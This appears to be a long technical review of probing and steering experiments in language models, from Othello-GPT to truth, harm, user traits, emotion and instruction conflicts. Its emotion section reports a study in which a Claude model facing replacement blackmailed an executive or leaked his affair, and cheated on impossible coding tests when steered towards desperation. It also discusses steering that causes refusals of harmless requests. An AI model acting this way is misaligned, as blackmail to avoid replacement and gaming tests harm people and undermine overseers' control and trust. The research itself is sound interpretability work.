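Nanda warns that general language models differ from Othello-GPT in several ways. Othello is much simpler than the world that text describes, and Othello-GPT is probably larger than its task requires, whereas language models always have more to learn than they can store. *MetaOthello* uses slightly more varied data, but its models learned only two games at a time, in equal proportions.

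Choosing the right variable is also harder in language. Li and colleagues knew the rules of the game and the exact state of every square, yet "black" and "white" were the wrong labels for a linear probe. Concepts such as politeness or danger have no formal rules that could suggest better labels.

Some evidence suggests that general models also encode facts about the world linearly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who used linear probes to decode the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical events from Llama-2. This supports using linear probes on such models, but gives no reason to expect steering to work as precisely as it does in Othello.

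### Spatial relations in a language model

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) applied probes and steering to simple scenes in text. Their main model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They built sentences such as "The cup is above the table" from 61 household objects and six relations: above, below, left, right, in front and behind. The test sentences used objects absent from the training sentences.

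Linear probes on the last token before the full stop identified the relation with 100% accuracy at layers 8, 16 and 24. This is weak evidence that the model represents space. The relation is written in the sentence and attention can copy it to the last token, so a probe that recognised only the word "above" would score just as well.

Tehenan and colleagues then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to reduce the relation directions to three dimensions. In that space, opposite relations pointed in nearly opposite directions. The table gives the cosine similarity at layer 24 between one relation's direction and the negative of the opposite relation's direction, so 1 means exactly opposite.

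| Pair | Full hidden state | Three dimensions | Steering successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above / below | 0.45 | 0.98 | 100 / 100 |
| Left / right | 0.96 | 1.00 | 100 / 79 |
| In front / behind | 0.11 | 1.00 | 62 / 5 |

In the full hidden state, only left and right were nearly opposite. The neat arrangement of the other pairs appears after the analysis discards most of the 3,072 dimensions, so it doesn't show that the model works in a three-dimensional space.

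To steer the model, Tehenan and colleagues converted the three-dimensional directions back into full vectors and added them at the final token, just before the model answered a question about where the object was. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer's words matched the relation they had steered towards, and 446 of 600 attempts (74.3%) succeeded. They suggest that "in front of" was difficult because it spans several tokens, but this doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, did far worse.

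A more basic problem is that the scoring would count steering as a success even if it only raised the logit of "above" and left the rest of the scene unchanged. Steering at the last token makes this explanation more plausible, because little computation remains before the answer for the change to affect anything else.

In a test closer to the Othello experiments, the experimenter would ask the model about something that follows from the steered relation. Suppose the text places a cup to the left of a book, and the experimenter steers the relation to "right" at the end of that sentence. When asked which object is further to the left, the model should now answer "book" instead of "cup". Steering that only raised the logit of "right" would not produce this change. The experimenter could also check whether the output of a probe for the book's position relative to the cup changes from "right"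 to "left", as it should.

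## Tests on truth, harm, user traits and emotion in chat models

Unlike Othello, conversation has no rules that determine how a model's answer should change after steering. Researchers have changed language models' answers by steering along directions for truth, harmfulness, user traits, emotions and output language. They usually read the hidden states first, to find or check a direction, and then measured the effect of steering only in the output.

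### Truth judgements

In an early demonstration, Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-2-13B, two older models without chat training, on simple statements such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan". Linear probes on the hidden state at the final full stop separated true statements from false ones. Some also worked on subjects quite different from those they were trained on. For example, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were at least 92% accurate on statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

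Probes trained on statements about the locations of cities did badly on negated versions of those statements. The differences between the mean activations for true and false statements were roughly perpendicular across the two sets, and those for "larger than" and "smaller than" pointed in nearly opposite directions. One possible explanation is that the models have no general direction for truth, though Marks and Tegmark favour another.

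Suppose truth lies along (1, 1), and another feature, such as the association between a city and its country, lies along (−1, 1). True plain statements, such as "Paris is in France", pair associated names, so the mean difference between true and false statements points along (1, 1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 2). True negated statements, such as "Paris is not in Japan", pair unrelated names, so the mean difference points along (1, 1) − (−1, 1) = (2, 0). The two mean differences are perpendicular even though truth has the same direction in both sets. Their average is (1, 1), so training on both sets together recovers the truth direction.

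Whether a truth probe works on new kinds of statements also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain factual statements were almost perfect on them from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. They worked on both kinds only from the middle layers onwards. An experimenter who tested only plain statements might choose layer 4 and get a direction that scores false negated statements as more true than true ones.

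To find out where to steer, Marks and Tegmark patched single hidden states between prompts that differed in one word. In LLaMA-13B, the states at the end of the statement in layers 7 to 13 affected the verdict, and these are the states they steered. The prompt listed labelled examples and ended with a new statement about a Spanish word, followed by "This statement is:". The output readout was the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". For false statements, they reported the effect as

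(steered readout − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements).

If the readout averages −0.4 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and steering raises it from −0.4 to 0.35, the effect is 0.75. An effect of 1 means the model accepts steered false statements as confidently as true ones. For true statements, the same calculation applies in the opposite direction.

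| Source of the direction | LLaMA-13B, false to true | LLaMA-13B, true to false | LLaMA-2-13B, false to true | LLaMA-2-13B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Cities, mean difference | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Cities and negations, mean difference | 0.95 | 1.41 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
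| Likely and unlikely text, logistic regression | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Likely and unlikely text, mean difference | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The strongest intervention changed LLaMA-13B's average answer from "TRUE" with 77% probability to "FALSE" with 92% probability. Adding negated statements to the training texts increased the effect in all eight comparisons, as the proposed explanation predicts.

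The advantage of the mean difference over logistic regression is harder to interpret. Marks and Tegmark scaled each push so that it would move the average false statement's score on the corresponding probe to that of the average true statement. This makes the push along a logistic direction shorter than the mean difference unless the two directions coincide, so part of the advantage may come from the larger push.

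The last row of the table is a bigger problem. Its directions come from text that was neither true nor false and differed only in whether the final token was likely. Marks and Tegmark describe the effects of such directions as much smaller, which is right for logistic regression. But the mean-difference direction for likely text closed about 60% of the gap between false and true statements, more than the logistic regression truth direction from cities did in any column. The model's verdict therefore depends on something besides truth, perhaps how plausible the text seems.

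This experiment steered the model's representation of whether a statement was true, and then measured only its choice between "TRUE" and "FALSE". The result shows that these directions affect the model's answer, but it doesn't show whether the model would go on to reason from the statement. For example, the experiment didn't test whether a model steered to accept that "uno" means "floor" would then translate "uno" as "floor" in a later sentence.

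### How general are truth directions?

Later studies disagree about how far truth probes generalise. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) finds that they transfer between tests of factual recall but not to specialised domains, while *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that they generalise well. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that both findings can be right, because a model can have some truth directions that work in every domain and others that work in only one.

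One study trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with five kinds of true and false statements, covering definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind mostly worked on the others, but they almost completely failed, with AUROCs of about 0.55, in two other situations. In the first, the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against the instruction. A probe trained on all the situations together did well on every one, so a probe's failure to transfer to a new situation is weak evidence that no shared direction exists.

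Ordinary cosine similarity can also make two probes look more different than they are. Suppose two probes have weights (1, 5) and (1, −5), and the two numbers in the hidden state have standard deviations of 1 and 0.01. The cosine similarity is −0.92, but the probes give almost identical scores because the second number hardly varies. Ying and colleagues weighted the similarity by the covariance of the test data, which gives 0.995 in this example if the two numbers vary independently. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted version explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. The weighted version is a good way to check whether two probes for B agree on natural texts, but it doesn't measure geometric leakage, which depends on the ordinary dot product.

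Ying and colleagues then steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They first found directions that worked across all domains, removed them, and searched what remained for directions specific to each domain. The test used 1,024 factual questions, each with the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured the model's output as the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers.

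Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These changes multiply the odds of the correct answer by only about 1.05 and 0.93. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not for steering it. They also offer a narrower explanation: the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, while the questions test only facts. The sycophancy-specific direction lowered the difference even more than the general one, which supports this explanation. No probe measured the hidden states after steering, so the experiment can't show whether the general direction failed to change the model's representation of the facts or changed it without affecting the answer.

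Chat training also changes how different kinds of truth relate to each other inside a model. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Experimenters should therefore refit their probes on the chat version instead of reusing those from the base model.

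### Harmfulness and refusal

A chat model usually declines harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so a direction that separates these two groups could represent harmfulness, refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish harmfulness from refusal in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

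They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the fixed template text between the request and the reply. The informative cases were the models' mistakes, such as refusing to say how to "kill the lights" in a room. The hidden states of wrongly refused harmless requests resembled those of other harmless requests at the end of the request, but resembled those of refused harmful requests at the end of the template. Harmful requests that the models accepted showed the opposite pattern.

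Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from mean differences at the first token and a refusal direction from mean differences at the second. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but adding either one to harmless requests made the models refuse more often. In Llama 3, the refusal rate reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, each at its best layer. The refusal rate alone therefore couldn't show whether the two directions did different things.

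The reply-inversion task was designed to separate a model's judgement of harm from its tendency to refuse. It adds a question after the request: "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." For a harmless request, the correct answer is "No". If steering makes the model judge the request harmful, the answer should change to "Certainly", even though that judgement would normally lead it to refuse.

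| Push applied to a harmless request | Effect on an ordinary reply | Answer to the added question |
|---|---|---|
| Towards harmfulness | More refusals | Moves to "Certainly" |
| Towards refusal | More refusals | Mostly stays "No" |

The first row is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects a judgement about the request. Pushing activations along this direction produces either a refusal or "Certainly" depending on the question, as we would expect if the model combines a judgement of harm with its instructions. A direction that simply raised the logits of one of these responses would not produce both. Pushing harmful requests away from harmfulness also had the expected effect, moving the answer to "No".

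The second row is much weaker evidence because Zhao and colleagues count "No" as a refusal token, even though it is the correct answer to the added question when the request is harmless. A model that answers "No" has complied with that question, and might have given the same answer without steering. The refusal direction might leave the model's judgement unchanged, or it might raise the logits of negative words and so hide a change in the judgement. The second possibility is plausible, since steering in the opposite direction on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly".

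Swapping the words would help separate these explanations. "No" would then mean that the request could cause harm, and "Certainly" would mean that it could not. Steering towards harmfulness should now produce "No". Steering towards refusal should leave "Certainly" unchanged if it affects neither the model's judgement nor its choice of words. Allowing a third answer, such as "I won't answer", would let the experimenter detect when the model refuses the question itself.

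Zhao and colleagues also used the harmfulness scores to classify requests that the models had handled wrongly. The scores correctly identified 79% to 100% of the harmless requests that the models had refused, depending on the model. They also correctly identified 94% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had accepted, but only 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2. This is good evidence that Llama 2 can recognise harm and still accept a request, but much weaker evidence for the other two models.

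This is the chat-model experiment closest to a combined test. It steered harmfulness and used an added question to measure the model's judgement of harm, which could be an intermediate step towards refusal. But it measured that judgement from the model's output, and under a different prompt from the one used for ordinary replies, so it doesn't show that the judgement caused the refusals in those replies.

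### The model's picture of its user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a chatbot that displays the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The user can change an estimate and get a new answer. The chatbot was LLaMa2Chat-13B, and the linear probes were trained on conversations in which language models played users with assigned traits.

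Chen and colleagues trained two sets of logistic probes for TalkTuner, one to read the model's guesses about the user and one to change them. For the reading probes, they added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or the name of another trait) to the conversation and used the hidden state at the last token. The trait should be easy to read there because the model is about to name it. For the control probes, they used the last token of the user's own message, where the model is preparing to answer the request. Earlier work had found that the best directions for reading often steer badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the control probes steered better because they were trained on many kinds of request instead of the single task of naming a trait.

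The steering test used 30 questions for each trait, chosen because their answers might depend on that trait, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, steered towards opposite values of the trait, such as older adult and adolescent. GPT-4 then had to match the two answers to the two values, which it would get right about half the time by guessing.

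| Trait | Accuracy of reading probes | Accuracy of control probes | Success when steering with reading probes | Success when steering with control probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 91% | 80% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 93% | 87% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 95% | 93% | 97% |

The control probes were slightly worse at reading and better at steering for every trait. Their steering advantage was 12 questions out of 120, and only one question for socioeconomic status. Both kinds of push had the same length, but Chen and colleagues seem to have chosen the layers and strength with the control probes in mind, which may have put the reading probes at a disadvantage. It is more certain that both sets of directions changed the answers in ways GPT-4 could recognise.

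Steering also had less obvious effects, such as changing the chatbot's factual claims along with its advice. When a user asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After Chen and colleagues set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said that no direct flights were available.

The experiment steered one trait and measured the effect only by having GPT-4 judge the text of the answers. GPT-4's success shows that the two answers differed in the expected way, but not that either one resembles what the model would tell a real user with that trait, or that steering left the model's estimates of other traits unchanged. Steering towards low socioeconomic status might also lower the model's estimate of the user's education, and this might cause part of the difference in the answers. The experiment could have used the reading probes to check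 for this.

### Emotion concepts

The most extensive of these studies is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, which develops Claude. The researchers computed directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion, spread over 100 topics, without using the emotion word or its direct synonyms. The researchers averaged the hidden states in each emotion's stories, starting from the 50th token of each story, and subtracted the average across all emotions. To avoid confounds, they then removed from each resulting direction the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral dialogues.

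The directions respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In otherwise identical messages where a user reported taking Tylenol and feeling great, the score for "terrified" in late layers was higher for a dose of 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg. The scores track the emotion relevant to the current or next few words, and don't stay high the whole time a character is supposed to feel an emotion. Scores just before the assistant's reply correlated at 0.87 with scores during the reply, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message.

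Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters expressed, hid or didn't mention their emotions. It chose the right emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores had little emotional content. The probe had probably learned peculiarities of its training dialogues, so its accuracy on held-out examples was misleading.

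The first steering experiment tested the model's preferences among 64 activities. The model chose between two activities at a time, and the researchers converted its choices into scores on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. They then steered at the tokens that described half of the activities. The "blissful" direction raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. On the usual version of this scale, an activity that had an even chance of being chosen over another would be chosen 77% of the time after gaining 212 points and 15% of the time after losing 303.

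This experiment links reading and steering unusually closely. For each of 35 emotions, the researchers measured how strongly the emotion's score predicted the unsteered preferences and how much steering along its direction changed them. The two measures correlated at 0.85 across the emotions. However, the 35 emotions are not independent tests, because their directions differ most in how pleasant the emotions are. A single effect of pleasantness could therefore produce much of the correlation.

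Pleasantness explains the results of the next experiment less easily. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an AI assistant at a fictional company that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. The table gives the blackmail rates after steering with a strength of 0.05, where 1 is the average length of a hidden state.

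| Direction | Push towards the emotion | Push away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Desperate | 72% | 0% |
| Calm | 0% | 66% |

Pushes towards "happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, although the emotions are opposites. These controls show that the effect depends on the particular emotion.

With stronger steering away from calm, the model often exposed the affair to the whole company, which didn't count as blackmail. The blackmail rate can therefore fall while the model's behaviour gets worse.

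Steering also affected coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% when the model was steered away from desperation at a strength of 0.1 to about 70% when it was steered towards desperation at the same strength. In the example Sofroniew and colleagues describe, the steered model's reasoning showed no sign of desperation. This makes it less likely that steering worked only by making the model write emotional words and then respond to them. In the blackmail runs, however, the reasoning became frantic, so some of the effect there may have come from the model responding to its own text.

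A third set of tests measured how the model responded to implausible claims, such as a user's belief that their paintings predict the future. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. Measuring sycophancy alone would have missed the harshness and made steering away from these emotions look like an improvement.

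These experiments are strong evidence that the emotion directions influence behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues call the resulting patterns "functional emotions" but do not claim that the model feels anything. The experiments steered emotions and mainly measured choices and behaviour, so they do not establish how one leads to the other. Desperation might make cheating seem more acceptable, make an honest solution seem impossible, or make the model search longer for loopholes.

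### Output language

Output language is easier to measure than emotion or harm because a program can count Chinese characters. Srivastav combined four steps that other studies often carry out separately: finding a direction that separates the languages, steering along it, clamping it, and repeating the steering along random directions of equal length.

At each layer, Srivastav took the 150 directions along which hidden states varied most and chose the one that best separated the languages, measured as the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation. Pushing Qwen from English to Chinese with a strength of 5 produced almost entirely Chinese text. A strength of 1 is the average difference between the two languages along the direction, so a strength of 5 takes the hidden state far beyond a typical Chinese one. A strength of 3 one layer earlier still gave 95% Chinese characters,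 and a strength of 2 was enough to turn Chinese output into English.

When the prompts were in Chinese, steering Qwen towards English cut the share of Chinese characters to 0.001, while random pushes of the same size left it at 0.866. But in Llama-3.2-1B, random pushes in late layers also partly changed the language, so steering results from those layers are less convincing. The best layers for steering also depended on the source and target languages. Steering switched Qwen from English to Spanish most readily at layers 5 to 7 and 17 to 21, but from Spanish to English at layers 12 to 17.

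Clamping had a large effect only at the last layer, so Srivastav concludes that the model commits to a language there. But each experiment clamped only one layer, so later layers may have recovered the language from the prompt.

Srivastav also claims that steering changes the language while preserving the meaning. In one example, the model refused a harmful question in Spanish without steering and in English with it. This is an informal check on a second variable, meaning, which should stay the same and did here. Another example counts against the claim. The unsteered model began to discuss a statement by a diabetes researcher, but when steered towards Spanish it produced text expressing hope that the information would be useful and asking what the question was about. A systematic test would compare the content of many steered and unsteered answers.

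### What the experiments measured after steering

| Steered variable | Measured after steering | Intermediate variable read |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of a statement | "TRUE" or "FALSE" | None |
| Truth, general or domain-specific | Right or wrong answer to a factual question | None |
| Harmfulness or refusal | Refusals, and the answer to a question about harm | Judgement of harm, through the output |
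| User traits | Answers, judged by GPT-4 | None |
| Emotions | Choices, blackmail, cheating, sycophancy | None |
| Output language | Language of the text | None |

None of the six main steering experiments used a probe to follow a second variable inside the steered model, and only the harmfulness experiment tried to read an intermediate variable at all. In the Othello experiments, Baldwin and Chawla and colleagues went further by steering one variable and then reading the board state. This is easier in Othello because the board state is an obvious step between the moves so far and the next move. In a chat model, the experimenter has to guess what the intermediate variable might be.

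Zhao and colleagues have directions for both harmfulness and refusal, at different tokens. They could steer harmless requests towards harmfulness and check whether the refusal score rises at the end of the template, before the model replies. Reading the score at a different token from the one steered would also limit geometric leakage.

The example of flights to Hawaii suggests a test that combines two of the studies. An experimenter could steer the model's representation of the user towards low socioeconomic status, add the statement "There are direct flights to Hawaii" to the conversation, and read the statement's score from a truth probe. If the score is lower than in an unsteered run, steering has probably changed how the model represents the fact. If the score stays high while the model denies that such flights exist, the model is giving this user an answer that conflicts with its representation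 of the fact. The probe's training data would need to include examples in which the model changed an answer to suit a user, since the probes that Ying and colleagues trained on ordinary facts mostly failed to detect such answers.

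## Information that can be read but does not steer behaviour

In four studies from 2026, linear probes read a variable accurately from a model's hidden states, but steering along at least one direction for that variable barely changed the model's behaviour. The model may not use the information, but there are at least four other possible explanations, and the studies differ in how well they rule those out.

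In the driving example, suppose a probe reads rain almost perfectly, but steering away from rain doesn't weaken the model's preference for "slowly".

| Explanation | In the driving example | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The information is unused | The model would write "slowly" in any weather | Change the weather in the prompt, and ablate the rain direction |
| The direction is wrong | The probe's direction predicts rain, but later layers respond to another one | Steer along directions found in different ways, with equal side effects |
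| The layer or token is wrong | The model has already chosen a speed before the steered layer | Patch whole hidden states from a dry run, layer by layer and token by token |
| The output has no room to move | "Slowly" falls only from 99.9% to 99% | Measure the logit difference, and use prompts where the model is undecided |
| The effect is non-linear | Rain matters only in combination with something else, or one added vector can't change how the model encodes it | Make two changes separately and together, and compare linear with non-linear probes |

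Changing the prompt is the easiest test to run and should come first. If the model gives the same answer whether the prompt describes a dry night or a wet one, rain has no effect on the answer for steering to reproduce.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes a measure called the probe gap to detect non-linear encoding. The method trains a small network to correct a hidden state before the model's output matrix converts it into an answer. The probe gap is the accuracy with this correction minus the accuracy without it. The paper treats a large gap as a sign that the encoding is non-linear and that steering is unlikely to work. But the network could also improve accuracy with a linear correction, so a large gap doesn't prove that the encoding is non-linear.

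### Open and settled losses

The realization effect is a pattern in how people take risks after a gain or a loss. A gambler who is 100 francs down and still playing has a paper loss, which becomes a realised loss when he settles up. According to the research that Walsh and Barkett cite, people take more risk after paper losses and less after realised ones. The usual explanation is that people judge the next bet together with a loss that is still open, so a chance to break even looks attractive. Once they have settled the loss, they judge the next bet separately.

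Walsh and Barkett first had 25 language models choose a bet between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5, collecting 54,450 responses. The wording affected the answers, but not in the way it affects people. For example, the models bet more after large realised losses than after small ones, the opposite of the human pattern.

The internal experiment used Gemma 3 4B. Walsh and Barkett computed a direction at layer 18 by taking the mean difference in activations between prompts with realised outcomes and prompts with paper outcomes. The realised version scored higher along this direction in 91.1% of 756 new pairs, with an average gap of 413 between the two versions. In the 324 pairs of betting and investment prompts used for steering, the realised version scored higher in 80.6%, with an average gap of 137.

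| Steering strength | Mean change in bet (francs) | Mean change in risk level |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| 50 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| 75 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| 100 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
| 150 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

The median change was zero at every strength. For pushes of −50 and 50, the part of the change in bets that reverses with the sign is only −2.3 francs, while the part that doesn't reverse is 9.5 francs. So if the bets responded at all, they mostly responded to the disturbance itself, whatever its direction. The risk level fell steadily as the push moved towards "realised", as one would expect from people after a loss, but only by 0.17 in total on a five-point scale. Walsh and Barkett give no confidence intervals.

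They favour the explanation that the direction tracks whether an outcome is settled but doesn't affect the computation that picks a number, which default values and other numbers in the prompt probably dominate. The strength of the push probably wasn't the main problem. If the scores and the pushes use the same unit-length direction, the strongest push exceeded the natural gap of 137 on these prompts. They also reject weakness as the explanation, but they argue that weak pushes in opposite directions should have had at least slightly opposite effects. This doesn't follow, since a push too weak to change the written number would have no visible effect in either direction.

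The best evidence that Gemma doesn't use the information comes from the unsteered runs. Across matched pairs, the difference in score hardly correlated with the difference in bets (0.07) or in risk levels (0.001). The lack of a human-like pattern in the 25 models also supports this conclusion, although it doesn't establish what Gemma does.

The other explanations remain possible. Walsh and Barkett steered at one layer and only at the last token, by which point the model may already have used the information. Written numbers are also a coarse measure, because if the model mostly writes a few round bets, a real change in its logits will rarely change the number it writes.

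In a control experiment, Gemma answered a direct question about whether each outcome was realised or on paper. A push of 100 raised the share of "realised" answers from 14.0% to 19.8%, and a push of −100 lowered it to 12.0%, so the direction may slightly affect answers to such a question. However, the control is too weak to show that the steering worked as intended, because the unsteered model was right only 52.0% of the time and some prompts contained the instruction twice by mistake.

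An experimenter could decide between the explanations by first measuring how much Gemma's bets change between the two versions of each prompt, using the log-probabilities of two fixed bets, such as 50 and 500 francs. If the bets don't change, the model doesn't use the distinction in this task. If they do, the experimenter could then run the search that Walsh and Barkett propose, steering at all tokens and at layers 14 to 22.

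### Cause and effect in yes-or-no answers

*Causal Tongue-Tie* tests models on questions whose evidence contradicts common sense, such as a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer. Each question is paired with one that swaps the cause and effect. A logistic probe predicts the answer that the evidence supports, and the output layer gives the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Both use the last token of the prompt from the same run.

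The probes were trained only on questions that agree with common sense. On 80 questions that contradict it, they were at least 96.9% accurate in nine chat models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, while the models' own answers were right only 35.0% to 52.5% of the time. According to the paper, the models encode the right answer, but common sense overrides it when they answer "Yes" or "No".

The probe result is less reliable than its accuracy suggests, because the label partly depended on the format of the question. A stricter test used six kinds of problem that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlation. The probe for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the model's own answers were both always right on these problems, which best controlled for other explanations, so the mismatch between probe and answers disappeared.

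The steering experiments used layer 27, the last layer, of Qwen2.5-7B. The direction was the main one along which the hidden states of commonsense questions differed from those of their twins. Without intervention, the model's next-token predictions for the two versions had an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.172. Projecting out (ablating) the direction reduced the divergence by 96.3% across 30 pairs. Removing a direction from nonsense questions reduced it by 31.7%, and removing a random direction had almost no effect.

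This shows that the output depends on the direction. But removing the direction was almost certain to make the twins' predictions more alike, because it was chosen for capturing most of the difference between twins and only the output step follows the last layer. The divergence also covers every token in the vocabulary, so it doesn't show that the direction affects the choice between "Yes" and "No".

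The one-number patch clamped the component along this direction. The method section describes taking the new value from the question's twin, but the reported runs used the same value for every question. The component averaged 24.1 for questions that contradict common sense and 26.3 for those that agree with it, a gap of about half a standard deviation. Setting the component to 26.3 for the first group changed accuracy from 50.0% to 51.2%, a difference of one question in 80. Setting it two standard deviations above 26.3 gave an accuracy of 48.7%.

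Accuracy could not have shown much here, because the right answer was "Yes" for 38 of the 80 questions. Even a patch that made the model answer "Yes" every time would have given an accuracy of 47.5%. The share of "Yes" answers is a better measure, and it rose from 67.5% to 71.3% with the larger value, a difference of only three questions. However, a test that pushes every answer the same way can't show whether the direction controls the right answer.

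In a further test, the experimenters took 42 questions the model had answered wrongly and replaced the whole hidden state with one from a commonsense question it had answered correctly. This corrected 24 of the answers (57.1%), while states from random questions corrected 13 (31.0%). The paper presents this as evidence that the full state carries enough information to correct the answer. But a model's prediction depends only on the last token's state after the last layer, so the replacement gave each question the other question's answer. The 57.1% is how often that answer happened to be right, and it doesn't show whether the model could have used its own information.

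Even if a model doesn't use information in one question format, it might also use it in another. When the same model chose between two arrows, one from cause to effect and one from effect to cause, it was right 98.8% of the time, compared with 26.3% for an ordinary question. The right arrow was apparently always option A, so a preference for A may have raised its score. But the model chose A less than 40% of the time when A was "Yes" and B was "No", so that preference is unlikely to explain the whole result.

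The patch may well have failed because it was applied at the wrong layer, since a probe was already 99.4% accurate at layer 8 and the intervention came 19 layers later. The model may also have been too confident for the patch to change its answers. For 41.3% of the questions, it gave one of the two answers a probability above 97%, so changing the answer would require moving the logit difference by at least 3.5. The data don't show whether the effect is non-linear.

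A better test would replace each question's component with its twin's at layers 8 to 24 and measure the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit. As a positive control, it would make the same change in the arrow format, with the right arrow equally often in each position. If the change reversed the choice of arrow but didn't affect the "Yes" and "No" logits, the direction would be able to steer the model's choice, but the ordinary answer would not depend on it. If neither changed, the first things to check would be the direction and the choice of layers.

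### Conflicting instructions

A developer's system instruction to a chat model can conflict with a user's instruction. *How Language Models Choose Sides* studies 41 such conflicts, for example between an instruction to use JSON and one to use plain text. A program checks which instruction the response followed. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction in only 10% of conflicts, the lowest share of eight models.

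Probes predicted which side of the conflict would win before the response began. At its best layer, a discriminant reached 0.97 balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes). A classifier given only the type of conflict and how the prompt presented it reached 0.80, so the hidden state added 17 points.

The steering experiment used four conflicts, each with the two instructions assigned both ways, which gave eight cases and 768 responses for every setting. Its measure was the genuine system compliance rate:

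genuine rate = genuine responses that follow the system / all genuine responses.

A response counts as genuine if it is not broken text, such as a repetition loop. Broken text can pass some checks for whether a response follows an instruction, because those checks look only for the absence of something. Suppose 80 of 100 responses are loops, and 30 of the loops pass the check for the system's instruction. If 2 of the other 20 responses follow that instruction, the raw rate is 32%, but the genuine rate is 10% (2 of 20). In the setting with 98.3% loops described earlier, only about 13 of the 768 responses could have been genuine.

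The filter doesn't catch everything. The check for present tense mostly counted past-tense verbs, so it accepted a future-tense response that told the user they would never find any bargains. When steering breaks most of the text, the genuine rate can also depend on the few unusual responses that pass the filter, so the experimenter should report the share of genuine responses alongside it.

| Direction at layer 12 | Genuine rate |
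|---|---|
| No steering | 0.132 |
| Discriminant, the best separator | 0.156 |
| Logistic probe for one conflict, strength 5 | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Mean of the four logistic probes, strength 5 | 0.395 |
| Mean of the four logistic probes, strength 7 | 0.530 |

Steering along the discriminant raised the rate by an amount small enough to be due to chance, while another direction at the same layer raised it fourfold. The discriminant was therefore clearly the wrong direction to steer along. The layer can't explain the difference, and the output was evidently able to change. An experimenter who had tried only the discriminant would probably have concluded that the signal has no influence on the model's choice.

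The paper explains the difference geometrically. A single probe fitted to all four conflicts gives most weight to those with the largest differences between the two outcomes, whereas the mean of four separate probes weights the conflicts equally. Averaging also weakens features peculiar to one conflict. Suppose each of the four probes is the sum of a shared vector and a specific vector of the same length, and all five vectors are perpendicular to one another. Each probe then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the shared vector, and the mean of the probes has a similarity of 0.89.

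The discriminant's failure fits the earlier finding that the best steering directions lie closer to the mean difference. Its calculation added only 0.000001 to each variance before inverting the covariance matrix. Sadeghi and Becker found an average variance per dimension of about 0.01 two layers later in the same model. If the variance at layer 12 is similar, λ was about one ten-thousandth of τ, far towards the probing end of their range. Steering with the plain mean difference would have been a useful test of this explanation, but *How Language Models Choose Sides* did not include it in its steering comparison.

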